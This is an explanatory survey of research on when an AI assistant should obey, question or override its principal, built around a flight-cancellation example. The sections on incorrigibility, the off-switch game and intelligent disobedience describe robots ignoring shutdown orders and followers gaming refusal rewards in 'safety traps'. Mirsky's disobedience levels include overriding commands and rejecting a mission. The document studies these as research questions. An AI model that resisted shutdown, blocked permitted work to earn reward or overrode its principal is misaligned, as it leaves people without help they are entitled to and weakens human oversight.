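Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. After six days, a program that allows only for random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a program that also allows for procrastination never does. When Alice finally does the work, the first program treats her whole record as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to its original value.

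*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) examines what a program learns from the choices of people with wrong beliefs about their environment. Even with unlimited data, a standard method learns a reward function that mixes the person's goals with their beliefs. The program then does what would be best if those beliefs were true, which may not be best for the person.

A proof by Skalse and Abate in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* helps explain why noise is easier to handle than false beliefs. If people are noisily rational and a program assumes the wrong amount of noise, it can still learn a reward function that ranks all courses of action correctly. This agrees with the result for the maximum-likelihood robot. But if the program is wrong about what people expect their actions to lead to, this is not guaranteed, however small the error. The principal with the flight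 has a false belief of this kind, about whether flying on Tuesday leads to a meeting. The proof does not show that small errors do much harm, because its definitions treat small and large errors in the learned reward alike.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations cannot rule out wrong explanations of people's behaviour, some of which would lead to serious losses. A program therefore needs assumptions that it cannot learn by observation. In the flight example, one might be that people seldom skip a whole series of meetings without telling anyone.

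### Errors that a trial period misses

The trial period would not detect the false belief about the meetings. It checks whether some preference could explain each order, and a wish to skip the meetings explains every cancellation. It detects a robot with a missing feature because that robot cannot explain the orders it receives, but this assistant has an explanation that fits every order and is still wrong.

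Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another error that a trial period can miss. A person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software records both as the same action. During the trial, the robot appears to predict the person perfectly. Afterwards it performs the bad version every time, and the losses can grow without limit. A travel assistant would have this fault if it did not distinguish between cancelling for a refund and cancelling without one.

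Carey's broader objection is that the guarantee against doing worse than blind obedience requires the robot to have correct probabilities for what the person wants. In one of Carey's examples, a risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe action is always worth 1. The person knows which case applies. A programming mistake gives one robot in ten a reward function with the wrong sign, so it values the −50 outcome at +54 and takes the risky action whatever the person orders. A faulty robot faces the bad case in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average reward. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative. A robot that always obeyed would average 1.5 if the person's orders were correct.

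Milli and colleagues recognise that a robot's model of a person will almost certainly contain errors. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make robots err on the side of obedience. The repeated cancellations complicate this advice. The obedient assistant did worse than the others while the principal was mistaken, but much better than one of them afterwards.

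### How much to read into an order

A person who knows that a robot is learning from them may choose actions partly to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what a robot should assume if it can't tell whether someone is teaching or just doing the task. They prove that it is safer to assume the person is just doing the task, and their experiments with human data support this.

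*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a block-building task to argue for the opposite view. At one point, a person who wants the first of two shapes has to place a block at the side, while a person who wants the second can place it at the side or on top. For a robot that takes actions literally, a block at the side is twice as likely if the person wants the first shape. If the robot started with a 30% probability for the first shape, seeing a block at the side raises it to only 46%, so the robot completes the second. A block on top would also point to the second shape, so the person can't use that turn to stop the robot from completing it. A robot that expects to be taught builds the first shape when it sees a block at the side, because it reasons that a person who wanted the second would have placed the block on top to make that clear.

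Neither side of this dispute considers false beliefs. A robot that reads more into each order will probably draw stronger conclusions from a mistaken one, but it may also respond sooner when the principal discovers the mistake and changes the order.

### When the person is learning

People make some mistakes less often as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that watches someone learn which actions suit them, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. They assume that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, the program can then do almost as well as the person by assuming that their latest choice is the one they like best. In the flight example, this would mean obeying the first request to keep a ticket instead of the ninth.

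The same assumption is not enough to reveal how much the person prefers one action to another, which an assistant needs to know to estimate C and O. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a program can learn this if the person gradually becomes noisily rational, because how often they choose each action then reflects how much they value it. Their results do not apply while a false belief persists, and cancelling more flights will not teach the principal the right day.

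### When the assistant knows about a danger

Hornig and Mirsky's *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) attributes a person's bad orders to missing information instead of noise. They base their model on a guide dog that refuses to step into the road because it can see a danger its handler cannot. The handler proposes an action, and the guide either obeys or refuses. The handler recognises actions that reach the goal, but only the guide can distinguish harmful actions from other ones. If a safe route to the goal exists, both players' best strategies lead to the goal, and the guide refuses only harmful actions.

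This guide never has to estimate p, because it always knows whether an action is harmful. It also has its own payoff, which rises by one point for each harmful action it refuses and falls by one for each harmless one. It can therefore gain from what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations in which the handler stays safe but can never reach the goal, while the guide keeps earning points for refusals. An assistant that earned credit for each mistaken cancellation it blocked would likewise have no reason to tell the principal the right date.

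Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine refusing an order must be able to give considered reasons, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals. If the assistant had kept the first flight and explained that the calendar still showed the meetings on Tuesdays, the principal would probably have noticed the mistake before asking to cancel the second flight.

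## Who should decide when each side has private information

The robots in the previous section could only obey an order or override it. An assistant can often also propose an action and let the principal decide. Whether it should depends on what each side knows. In the flight example, the principal knows whether they want to attend the meeting, the assistant knows what the calendar lists, and neither can see the other's information. Researchers have modeled this problem as several games, which differ in who knows what and in what the assistant can do with its knowledge.

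### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with one action to propose. The robot can carry out the action at once, do nothing, or wait for a person to approve or refuse it. The action is worth U to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. Both receive the same payoff, but the person knows U and the robot has only a probability distribution for it.

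Suppose that waiting costs nothing and that the person is rational, approving the action if U is positive and refusing it if U is negative. Waiting then earns U or 0, whichever is larger. Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of the two is at least as good as U, which the robot would get by acting at once, and at least as good as 0, which it would get by doing nothing. The same must be true on average, so

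gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

is never negative. This is the result that free information cannot hurt, with the person's decision in place of an answer. The gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative.

For example, a robot's belief about U might be a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. If it cannot wait for the person's decision, it should act, which gains 1 on average. There is a 31% chance that the action is harmful, and a harmful action loses 1.28 on average. A rational person would refuse the harmful actions, so waiting improves the average outcome by about 0.40 (0.31 × 1.28). If interrupting the person reduces utility by more than 0.40, the robot should act without waiting.

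| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 40% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 7% | 0.06 |
| −1 | 2 | 69% | 0.40 |

In the last row, a robot that could not wait would do nothing. Waiting yields the same 0.40 as in the second row, but by letting good actions through rather than stopping bad ones.

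A designer who wanted a robot to wait more often could make it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Additional uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The flight example fits this game if the proposed action is cancelling and doing nothing means keeping the seat. At p = 0.2, waiting for a principal who always decides correctly gains 8, the same as the value of a perfect answer.

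### When the person makes mistakes

Waiting helps only because the person's decision depends on U. If the person refused 31% of proposals at random, waiting would yield 0.69 on average, compared with 1 for acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler decide whether it stops.

They also analyse a noisily rational person, who approves the action with probability

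π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

As in the previous section, a higher β means more errors. With the same belief as before (mean 1, standard deviation 2), the gain from waiting falls as β rises:

| Person's judgment | Chance of approving an action that loses 1 | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 27% | 0.21 |
| β = 2 | 38% | 0 |
| β = 4 | 44% | −0.21 |
| Coin toss | 50% | −0.50 |

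For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the gain into two parts:

gain from waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

A correction is a decision that goes against what the robot would have done by itself. π′ measures how quickly the chance of approval rises with U. At β = 1, the person refuses 35% of proposals. The second term is the 0.35 per proposal that these refusals would lose if they fell equally on good and bad actions. Because they fall mostly on bad actions, the first term adds back 0.56, leaving a gain of 0.21.

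The two terms are equal when β = σ²/(2|μ|), which is 2 in this example. If the standard deviation were 4 instead of 2, waiting would be better for β up to 8, so a robot should tolerate more carelessness when it knows less.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, assume neither a normal belief nor this pattern of errors. They show that the robot needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average gain if good, its average loss if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. If r₊ is the chance that the person approves a good action and r₋ the chance that they refuse a bad one, waiting earns

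P(good) × r₊ × gain − P(bad) × (1 − r₋) × loss.

In the worked example, the action is good 69% of the time, with an average gain of 2.02, and bad 31% of the time, with an average loss of 1.28. If the person makes errors at the same rate whatever is at stake, acting at once is better than waiting for their decision when that rate is above 22%. A noisily rational person at β = 2 is wrong about 31% of the time, but waiting for them is still as good as acting at once, because most of their errors concern actions that make little difference.

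The formula also separates the person's two kinds of error, allowing bad actions and refusing good ones. If they catch every bad action, waiting is worthwhile as long as they wrongly refuse fewer than 28% of the good ones. If they miss half of the bad actions, the limit falls to 14%.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object to Wängberg and colleagues' model of error, which treats a fallible person as someone who sometimes tries to get the worst outcome. They think it more realistic that people struggle to tell similar options apart. In their example, a robot learns someone's taste from comparisons of risottos with different amounts of butter, then proposes a new recipe. Like Wängberg and colleagues, they find that a robot has a reason to wait only if it is uncertain what the person wants. They add that the person gains nothing by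 lying about their preferences. Their objection doesn't affect the formula, since the value of waiting depends on how often the person is wrong and not on why.

A false belief produces particularly damaging errors. A noisily rational person at β = 2 would almost never approve an action that loses 100, but a principal who has the day wrong does. In the formula, r₊ is 1 for the flight, because a principal who is right always confirms, and r₋ is q, the chance that a question reveals the mistake. An assistant that waits has to accept the principal's decision, just like the assistant that asked "Are you sure?" and obeyed every answer. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if q is above 0.6, even when the wait itself loses nothing.

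### Costly feedback and repeated decisions

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, drop three assumptions of the off-switch game in turn: that the person's feedback is free, that the person is rational, and that the game has only one round.

If giving feedback is a burden, the best robot sometimes acts without waiting for it. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would be too annoying to use. Suppose a job has ten steps, the robot has the same belief about U as before at each step, and each interruption lowers utility by 0.5. Asking about every step loses 5 from the interruptions and gains about 4 from the answers.

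The robot could instead ask once about the whole plan, but people are worse at judging long plans than single steps. In an example by Freedman and Gleave, the person wrongly stops one good plan in ten. With the same belief about U, and a person who makes no other errors, waiting would still be worth 0.26 instead of 0.40. Enough additional errors would remove the gain. A designer therefore has to choose whether the robot asks many easy questions or a few hard ones.

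When the game has several rounds, the outcome depends on how the person can refuse. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which one available action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the person can refuse only by telling it to shut down for good. A robot that maximises the person's payoff should disregard that instruction and propose the other action, because up to 99 useful rounds remain. The conflict between obeying and helping goes away if the person can also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the work. A principal likewise needs a way to refuse a cancellation without telling the assistant to stop handling the trip.

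Waiting may also do harm because of what others do in the meantime. If two travellers' assistants both want the last seat on Thursday, the one that waits for approval may lose it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) examines whether assistants that would each wait for a person when working alone still wait when there are several of them.

### The File Deletion Game

In the off-switch game, the robot has no information that the person lacks. The person knows U, so a rational person should make the final decision unless asking is too burdensome. In the flight example, however, the assistant has seen a calendar entry that the principal has overlooked.

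Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. The players still share one payoff, the person is still rational, and waiting is still free. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has code that might do it. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

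| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. The assistant can run it, drop it, or wait for the person's decision, but it cannot tell the person which type of code it has.

Suppose the assistant always waits. A person with version 1.0 faces an equal chance of 3 and −5, which averages −1, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 faces an equal chance of −1 and 5, which averages 2, so they approve. Over the four combinations, the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

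Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only if the code is modern. Legacy code earns 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. With modern code, the person refuses on 1.0, which earns 0, and approves on 2.0, which earns 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest any pair of strategies can achieve.

The person makes the same decisions under both policies, refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0. The difference in payoff comes from legacy code on version 1.0. The person refuses it because it might be modern code, so an assistant that always waits loses a good outcome. An assistant that acts on legacy code without waiting for approval gains 3 in that case and loses nothing on version 2.0, where the person would have approved anyway.

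The average depends on which cases the assistant decides itself. If it ran modern code at once and waited on legacy code, the average would be 3/4, which is worse than always waiting. If it ran everything at once, the average would be only 1/2.

### When one side can decide alone

Garber and colleagues also prove when one side can decide alone. If the assistant's information adds nothing relevant to what the person knows, the assistant can always wait without lowering the payoff. If the person's information adds nothing relevant to what the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to wait. The better-informed side only has to know whatever the other side knows that bears on the decision, because it can then work out and use what the other would have contributed.

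In the File Deletion Game, neither side has this advantage. But if the assistant could tell the person what type of code it had, the person would know everything relevant and could decide alone. They would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise from 7/4 to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The person could equally tell the assistant which version they had and let it decide. Garber and colleagues show that, in general, if one side can pass on all of its information, the other side can decide.

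The principal with the flight is in a similar position, since they can be wrong about the date and still know other things that matter. Suppose the assistant has confirmed that the meeting is on Tuesday. It still thinks there is a 20% chance that the principal would rather stay at home, so keeping the flight has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the principal decides without hearing the date, they cancel, and the expected loss is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the assistant tells them the date and they take it in, they decide correctly, and the only loss is 1 for asking.

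Here the assistant should tell the principal the date and let the principal decide, because the date fits into one sentence, while the principal's reasons for wanting to travel or stay at home may take much longer to explain. If the principal cannot be reached, the decision must rest on either the principal's information or the assistant's, both of which are incomplete. Relying on the assistant's is better here because a wrong cancellation does so much harm.

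One might expect an assistant to leave more decisions to a person who knows more, but Garber and colleagues construct a case where the opposite is best. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the person sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. The assistant should wait for both types. A person whose version starts with 1 refuses, because the average of the four possible outcomes is negative, and a person whose version is 2.0 approves. The average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. Running type A at once would lower it to 5/6.

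Now suppose the person can see the full version number. If the assistant still waits with both types, the person refuses on 1.0 and approves on the other two versions, which averages 7/6. The assistant does better if it runs type A at once and waits only with type B, which averages 4/3. The person can judge type B very well because they can tell 1.0 from 1.1. But on 1.0 they would still refuse type A, because they cannot tell it from type B, so the assistant should not ask them about type A.

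Giving the person more information raised the payoff from 1 to 4/3, even though the person then made fewer decisions. How often an assistant waits is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves the person. Garber and colleagues also find that making the assistant less informed can lead it to wait less, as can giving it one more message to send if it still cannot say everything it knows.

Better information can never lower the payoff if both sides use the best pair of strategies, but it can if the person ignores what the assistant's waiting implies. Garber and colleagues consider this realistic because experiments suggest that people who cannot coordinate in advance reason only one or two steps ahead.

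Their players also know the rules of the game and give every possibility its correct probability. Someone with version 1.0 knows that the code might be modern, but the principal with the wrong day may never have considered that the meeting might be on Tuesday. Such a principal can use what the assistant knows only if they notice that it is telling them something.

### A question that is not taken as a warning

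Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies what happens when the person does not notice a danger. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will fall, but the operator on the floor cannot see this. Only the operator knows how much they value safety compared with speed.

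For an operator who cares about safety, the quick retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the retrieval looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If the robot asked, an operator who treated the question as routine would approve. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls.

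Suppose instead both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns from the question that the shelf is unsafe, and stops the robot. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that this operator is one who would want to stop it. Asking therefore gains an average of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 when there is a hazard. Hazards occur in 30% of cases, so the average gain is 96 per retrieval.

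If the operator treats the question as routine, they will stop the robot only if they already think a hazard is more than about 34% likely. If they treat it as a warning, their earlier estimate no longer matters. Tong describes the difference as the loss from communication that is not credible, and suggests designing systems to ask rarely enough that their questions are informative.

The same can happen with the flight. Earlier, 3% of people who said that a meeting had moved were wrong, and a conflicting calendar entry raised the chance to 20%. If the assistant asks "Are you sure?" before every cancellation, a principal who judges their own reliability correctly still puts the chance that they are wrong at 3%, which is below the 9.1% threshold, so they confirm. If they know that the assistant asks only when its records conflict with the request, the question raises their estimate to 20%,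 and they have good reason to check the date. Mentioning the calendar entry gives them that reason even if they don't know when the assistant asks.

Tong also looks at how the operator might learn over many rounds. The operator may become more suspicious of quick retrievals after seeing several stacks fall. The robot can also ask even when it expects approval this time, so that the operator takes the next question seriously. Asking then leaves the robot worse off in the current round, so it makes sense only if the robot puts enough weight on later rounds and thinks it likely enough that this operator would want to stop it.

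### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

In the games so far, a person makes the final decision whenever the assistant waits. In the guide-dog game from the previous section, Hornig and Mirsky let the assistant make it. The leader, who recognises only the steps that reach the goal, proposes a step. The follower, which can also tell harmful steps from harmless ones, then obeys or refuses.

If the follower refuses, both players stay where they are and the leader proposes again. The leader gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if harmed, and either event ends the game. The follower gains 1 for refusing a harmful step, loses 1 for refusing any other step, and gets nothing when the leader reaches the goal.

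With one step left to play, a leader who can reach the goal proposes the step that does so, and the follower obeys because refusing would lose the follower a point. If no step reaches the goal, the leader can propose any step, because the follower refuses harmful steps and obeys harmless ones, and the leader ends with 0 either way.

Longer games can contain safety traps, where the follower keeps earning points for refusals and the leader never reaches the goal. From any situation in a trap, no single step reaches the goal, and every harmless step leads to another situation in the trap.

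A travel assistant that could only block requests would create a similar problem. Suppose the principal decides to go by train and keeps choosing trains that arrive after the meeting. The assistant is right to refuse each booking, but if it cannot mention the flight or suggest an earlier train, the principal still has no way booked to reach the meeting on time.

When a step to the goal is available, the leader can keep proposing it, and the follower loses a point for each refusal. Hornig and Mirsky therefore conclude that the best strategies lead to the goal whenever a safe route exists.

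The payoffs do not seem to guarantee this when the leader has to cross unfamiliar ground first. Suppose a room has three corridors, two dangerous and one safe, and the safe one ends next to the exit. The leader cannot tell them apart and tries each in turn. A follower that allows the safe corridor refuses at most two dangerous ones first, so it earns at most 2 points. A follower that refuses all three keeps the leader in the room and earns 2 − 1 = 1 point for every three proposals, and it can go on doing so. After nine proposals it has 3 points, more than the helpful follower can ever earn.

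Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in a follower that needs no reward for reaching the goal, because a designer can then build a safety system that has no information about the person's destination. The disadvantage, in the corridor example, is that this follower does not let the leader through the safe corridor the first time the leader proposes it. A follower that shared the leader's payoff, as in an assistance game, would do so, but it would need information about the leader's destination.

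Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems, unlike this follower, make mistakes about which steps are harmful, which makes a trap dangerous. If the follower misses one harmful step in a hundred, a leader who proposes a hundred harmful steps has a 63% chance of being hurt. A follower that mistakenly refuses a harmless step could also keep the leader from a goal they could have reached safely.

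Blocking is also a very limited way to help. *R-HTN* (2026) describes planning software that, when a user's command would break one of its rules, changes its plan to keep the rule while still trying to achieve what the user wanted. The paper compares this to a guide dog that waits until the road is clear and then crosses. If a user asked to change a ticket to Thursday but the meeting had moved to Wednesday, such an assistant could propose Wednesday, while a blocking assistant could only refuse the change.

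### Degrees of disobedience

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) sorts disobedience by AI systems into six levels, modelled on those used for self-driving cars. The form disobedience takes at each level depends on how much the system may do by itself.

| Level | Autonomy | Form of disobedience | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None, though a fault may look like it | A factory arm stops because its motor has failed |
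| 1 | Supports the person's own actions | Offers help or corrections unasked | A writing tool corrects a spelling |
| 2 | Acts alone on defined sub-tasks | Ignores a command | A robot vacuum refuses to continue towards a small animal |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions | Takes over for a limited time | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's suturing when it detects bleeding |
| 4 | Acts alone within set limits | Breaks one of the limits | A warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to remove explosives from a fire |
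| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | Rejects its mission | A farm-management system switches the farm to a crop outside its mission |

A guide dog that refuses to cross the road is at level 2, as is the follower in Hornig and Mirsky's game. A dog that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly controls where both of them go. In the flight example, mentioning the calendar entry is roughly level 1, and leaving the seat booked is roughly level 2. Rearranging the rest of the trip without asking would be closer to level 3.

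Mirsky also describes how a system should decide whether to disobey, using a five-step model from earlier work with Peter Stone. The system keeps a standing aim, such as the handler's safety, and works out what the person wants now. It then infers the person's plan for getting it and checks whether that plan conflicts with either aim. If it finds a conflict, it can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or override the command. For example, a guide robot might judge the next turn safe but recognise that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. It can then suggest a different route immediately instead of refusing at the kerb.

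The levels describe how far a system departs from what it was told, and a higher level is not necessarily better. Mirsky observes that systems that take over from a person are most common in navigation, where the destination is clear, the rules are well defined and sensor data arrives quickly. They are riskier in surgery, education and mental health care, where the system must work out what the person is trying to achieve. This fits the rule that Garber and colleagues prove, because a vehicle's sensors may cover nearly everything the driver knows about the road ahead, while teachers and patients know much about their own aims that sensors don't record.

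## How stakes, reversibility and interruption move the thresholds

So far C, O and k have been fixed numbers, and the principal has always lost 100 from a wrong cancellation. In practice, an airline may restore a cancelled ticket within a day, and a question that is normally no trouble may be very unwelcome during a presentation. Such details can move the thresholds a long way.

### Undoing a mistake

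Let r be the chance that someone notices a wrong cancellation and undoes it in time, and u the cost of undoing it. The expected loss from wrongly complying is then

(1 − r)C + ru,

which replaces C in the earlier formulas. With r = 0.95 and u = 2, it falls from 100 to 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9. The level of p below which the assistant should cancel without asking rises from 1% to about 14%. At p = 0.2, asking is still slightly better than cancelling (1 against 1.4). But an assistant that cannot reach the principal should now cancel the flight, because keeping it still has an expected loss of 8.

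The table shows how the result depends on r, with u = 2 and k = 1.

| r | Expected loss from a wrong cancellation, C = 100 | Comply below | Expected loss from a wrong cancellation, C = 1,000 | Comply below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.0 | 34% | 12 | 8.3% |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14% | 52 | 1.9% |
| 90% | 11.8 | 8.5% | 102 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 51 | 2.0% | 501 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 100 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Each percentage-point drop in r adds about 1 to the expected loss when C is 100, and about 10 when C is 1,000. When an error would be very harmful, the assistant therefore needs to know whether r is 99% or 95%, but it will seldom have enough past cases to tell.

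A false belief also makes r lower than it looks. An airline may refund any cancellation within 24 hours, but a principal who thinks the meeting is on Thursday will read the cancellation notice and see nothing wrong. If only three in ten such principals discover the mistake within the day, r is 0.3 and the threshold falls back to 1.4%. Someone who clicked the wrong flight by accident would probably notice at once. The assistant has to estimate r for the kind of mistake it suspects, because the refund policy sets only an upper limit.

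The assistant can raise r by adding to the notice that the calendar still shows the meeting on Tuesday and that the ticket can be restored until noon tomorrow. This is much like asking the question after acting instead of before. A principal who was right doesn't have to reply, but the notice fails if a principal who was mistaken reads it too late. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about AI agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. They recommend that such requests make it clearer whether an action can be reversed.

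An override can also be hard to undo. When there is a deadline, doing nothing can be as final as acting, even if it feels cautious. O is 10 only if the principal can still cancel a day later. If instead a refund worth 60 expires at midnight, wrongly keeping the flight loses 60. An assistant that cannot ask should then keep the flight only if p is above 37.5%, so at p = 0.2 it should cancel.

### A step that keeps both outcomes open

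Suppose the assistant can exchange the ticket for a changeable one at a loss of 0.5, and will learn the truth about the meeting before Tuesday. It can then correctly cancel or keep the flight, so the total loss is 0.5. Exchanging beats asking, which has a loss of 1, at every value of p. It beats cancelling when p is above 0.5% and keeping the original ticket when p is below 95%, so between those values it is the best of the four options.

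That result depends heavily on the truth coming out by itself. If nothing new emerges, the assistant faces the original choice again, with an expected loss of 8 at p = 0.2. Let h be the chance that the truth emerges in time. The exchange then has an expected loss of 0.5 + 8(1 − h), which is less than 1 only if h is above about 94%. The assistant does better to exchange the ticket now and, if the matter is still open the evening before the flight, ask then. If the question always works, that plan has an expected loss of 0.5 + (1 − h) and beats asking at once whenever h is above 50%.

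The exchange is also a small override, because the principal did not request it and it spends their money. For other tasks, an assistant can use a cheaper version, such as moving files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them, or saving an angry email as a draft instead of sending it.

### Quasi-option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general argument for such steps in 1974, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper. Arrow and Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If the planner compares the average benefits of developing and preserving without considering that they may learn more later, they will develop too often, because preserving the area lets them develop it later if new information favours that. Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of keeping this choice open quasi-option value. It exists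 even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

In the flight example with p = 0.05, cancelling has an expected loss of 5 and keeping the seat has an expected loss of 9.5, so an assistant that has to decide now should cancel. If the organiser will send round an agenda tonight that gives the date, the assistant can wait, act on the agenda and avoid both errors, which reduces its expected loss from 5 to 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 5, and the assistant should wait as long as the loss from the delay is less than 5.

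The quasi-option value is the value of information to an assistant that has kept its options open, so it cannot be negative. But waiting can still be wrong. For example, if the airline's cancellation fee rises by 6 this evening, waiting costs an extra 6 whenever the request turns out to be sound, or 5.7 on average, and the assistant should cancel now. If the agenda has only a 50% chance of arriving, the quasi-option value is 2.5.

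The argument also assumes that information arrives whether or not the assistant acts, but sometimes only acting produces it. A principal who never rereads the calendar may discover the mistake when a colleague sees the cancellation and asks why the principal isn't coming. The assistant would then learn nothing by waiting, and if it could still reverse the cancellation, cancelling might be the better way to find out.

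### When to ask during a long task

Delaying a question has different consequences when the assistant keeps working in the meantime. An assistant told to rearrange a trip around the wrong date might cancel the flight, move the hotel booking and write to the client, all based on that date. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of a clarification changes as such work proceeds.

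The study used 84 tasks from the *LHAW* benchmark, in which the instructions lack something the agent needs: the goal (such as the required file format), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (such as a date range) or background context. The tasks came from three older benchmarks, covering software tool use, simulated office work and repairs to real code. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three kinds, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the tool tasks.

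For each model and task, Gulati and colleagues first counted how many actions the agent took with complete instructions. They then ran the agent with incomplete instructions and inserted a user message containing the missing information, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. In two further conditions, the agent had the information from the start or never received it. The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of the information at each point, not how well the agents asked for it. The experiment took more than 6,000 runs.

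Gulati and colleagues expected the value to fall according to

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − m(t)),

where V(t) is the value of a clarification at time t and m(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing fact. If 60% of them do, the clarification is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. The formula treats completed actions as impossible to undo, which amounts to setting r at 0.

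The table shows the percentage chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. It omits the context tasks, of which there were very few, and the constraint tasks on which even complete instructions made no difference.

| Task and missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
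| Tools, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Office, goal | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Office, input | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Code, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit had gone. In one task the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but without clarification the agents chose JSON. When the clarification came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format. Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, partly because an agent that doesn't know which table to use can look through the database and find it.

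Gulati and colleagues also state that a clarification after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than none at all. Their figures only partly support this. The clearest support comes from clarifying inputs on the tool tasks, where agents succeeded 25% of the time with a message at the 90% point and 33% without one, but this comparison rests on just 28 pairings of task and model. On the code tasks, even the latest clarification did better than none, possibly because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable gains were for goals and constraints without which the task would fail, and only when the message came by the 30% point. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that early clarification is better, at least for goals, but only weak evidence that late clarification does harm.

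Later messages led to more wasted work. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that did not appear in the fully informed runs rose from 0% when the message came 10% of the way through to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. On the code tasks, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on the waste, since some of those actions were useful exploration.

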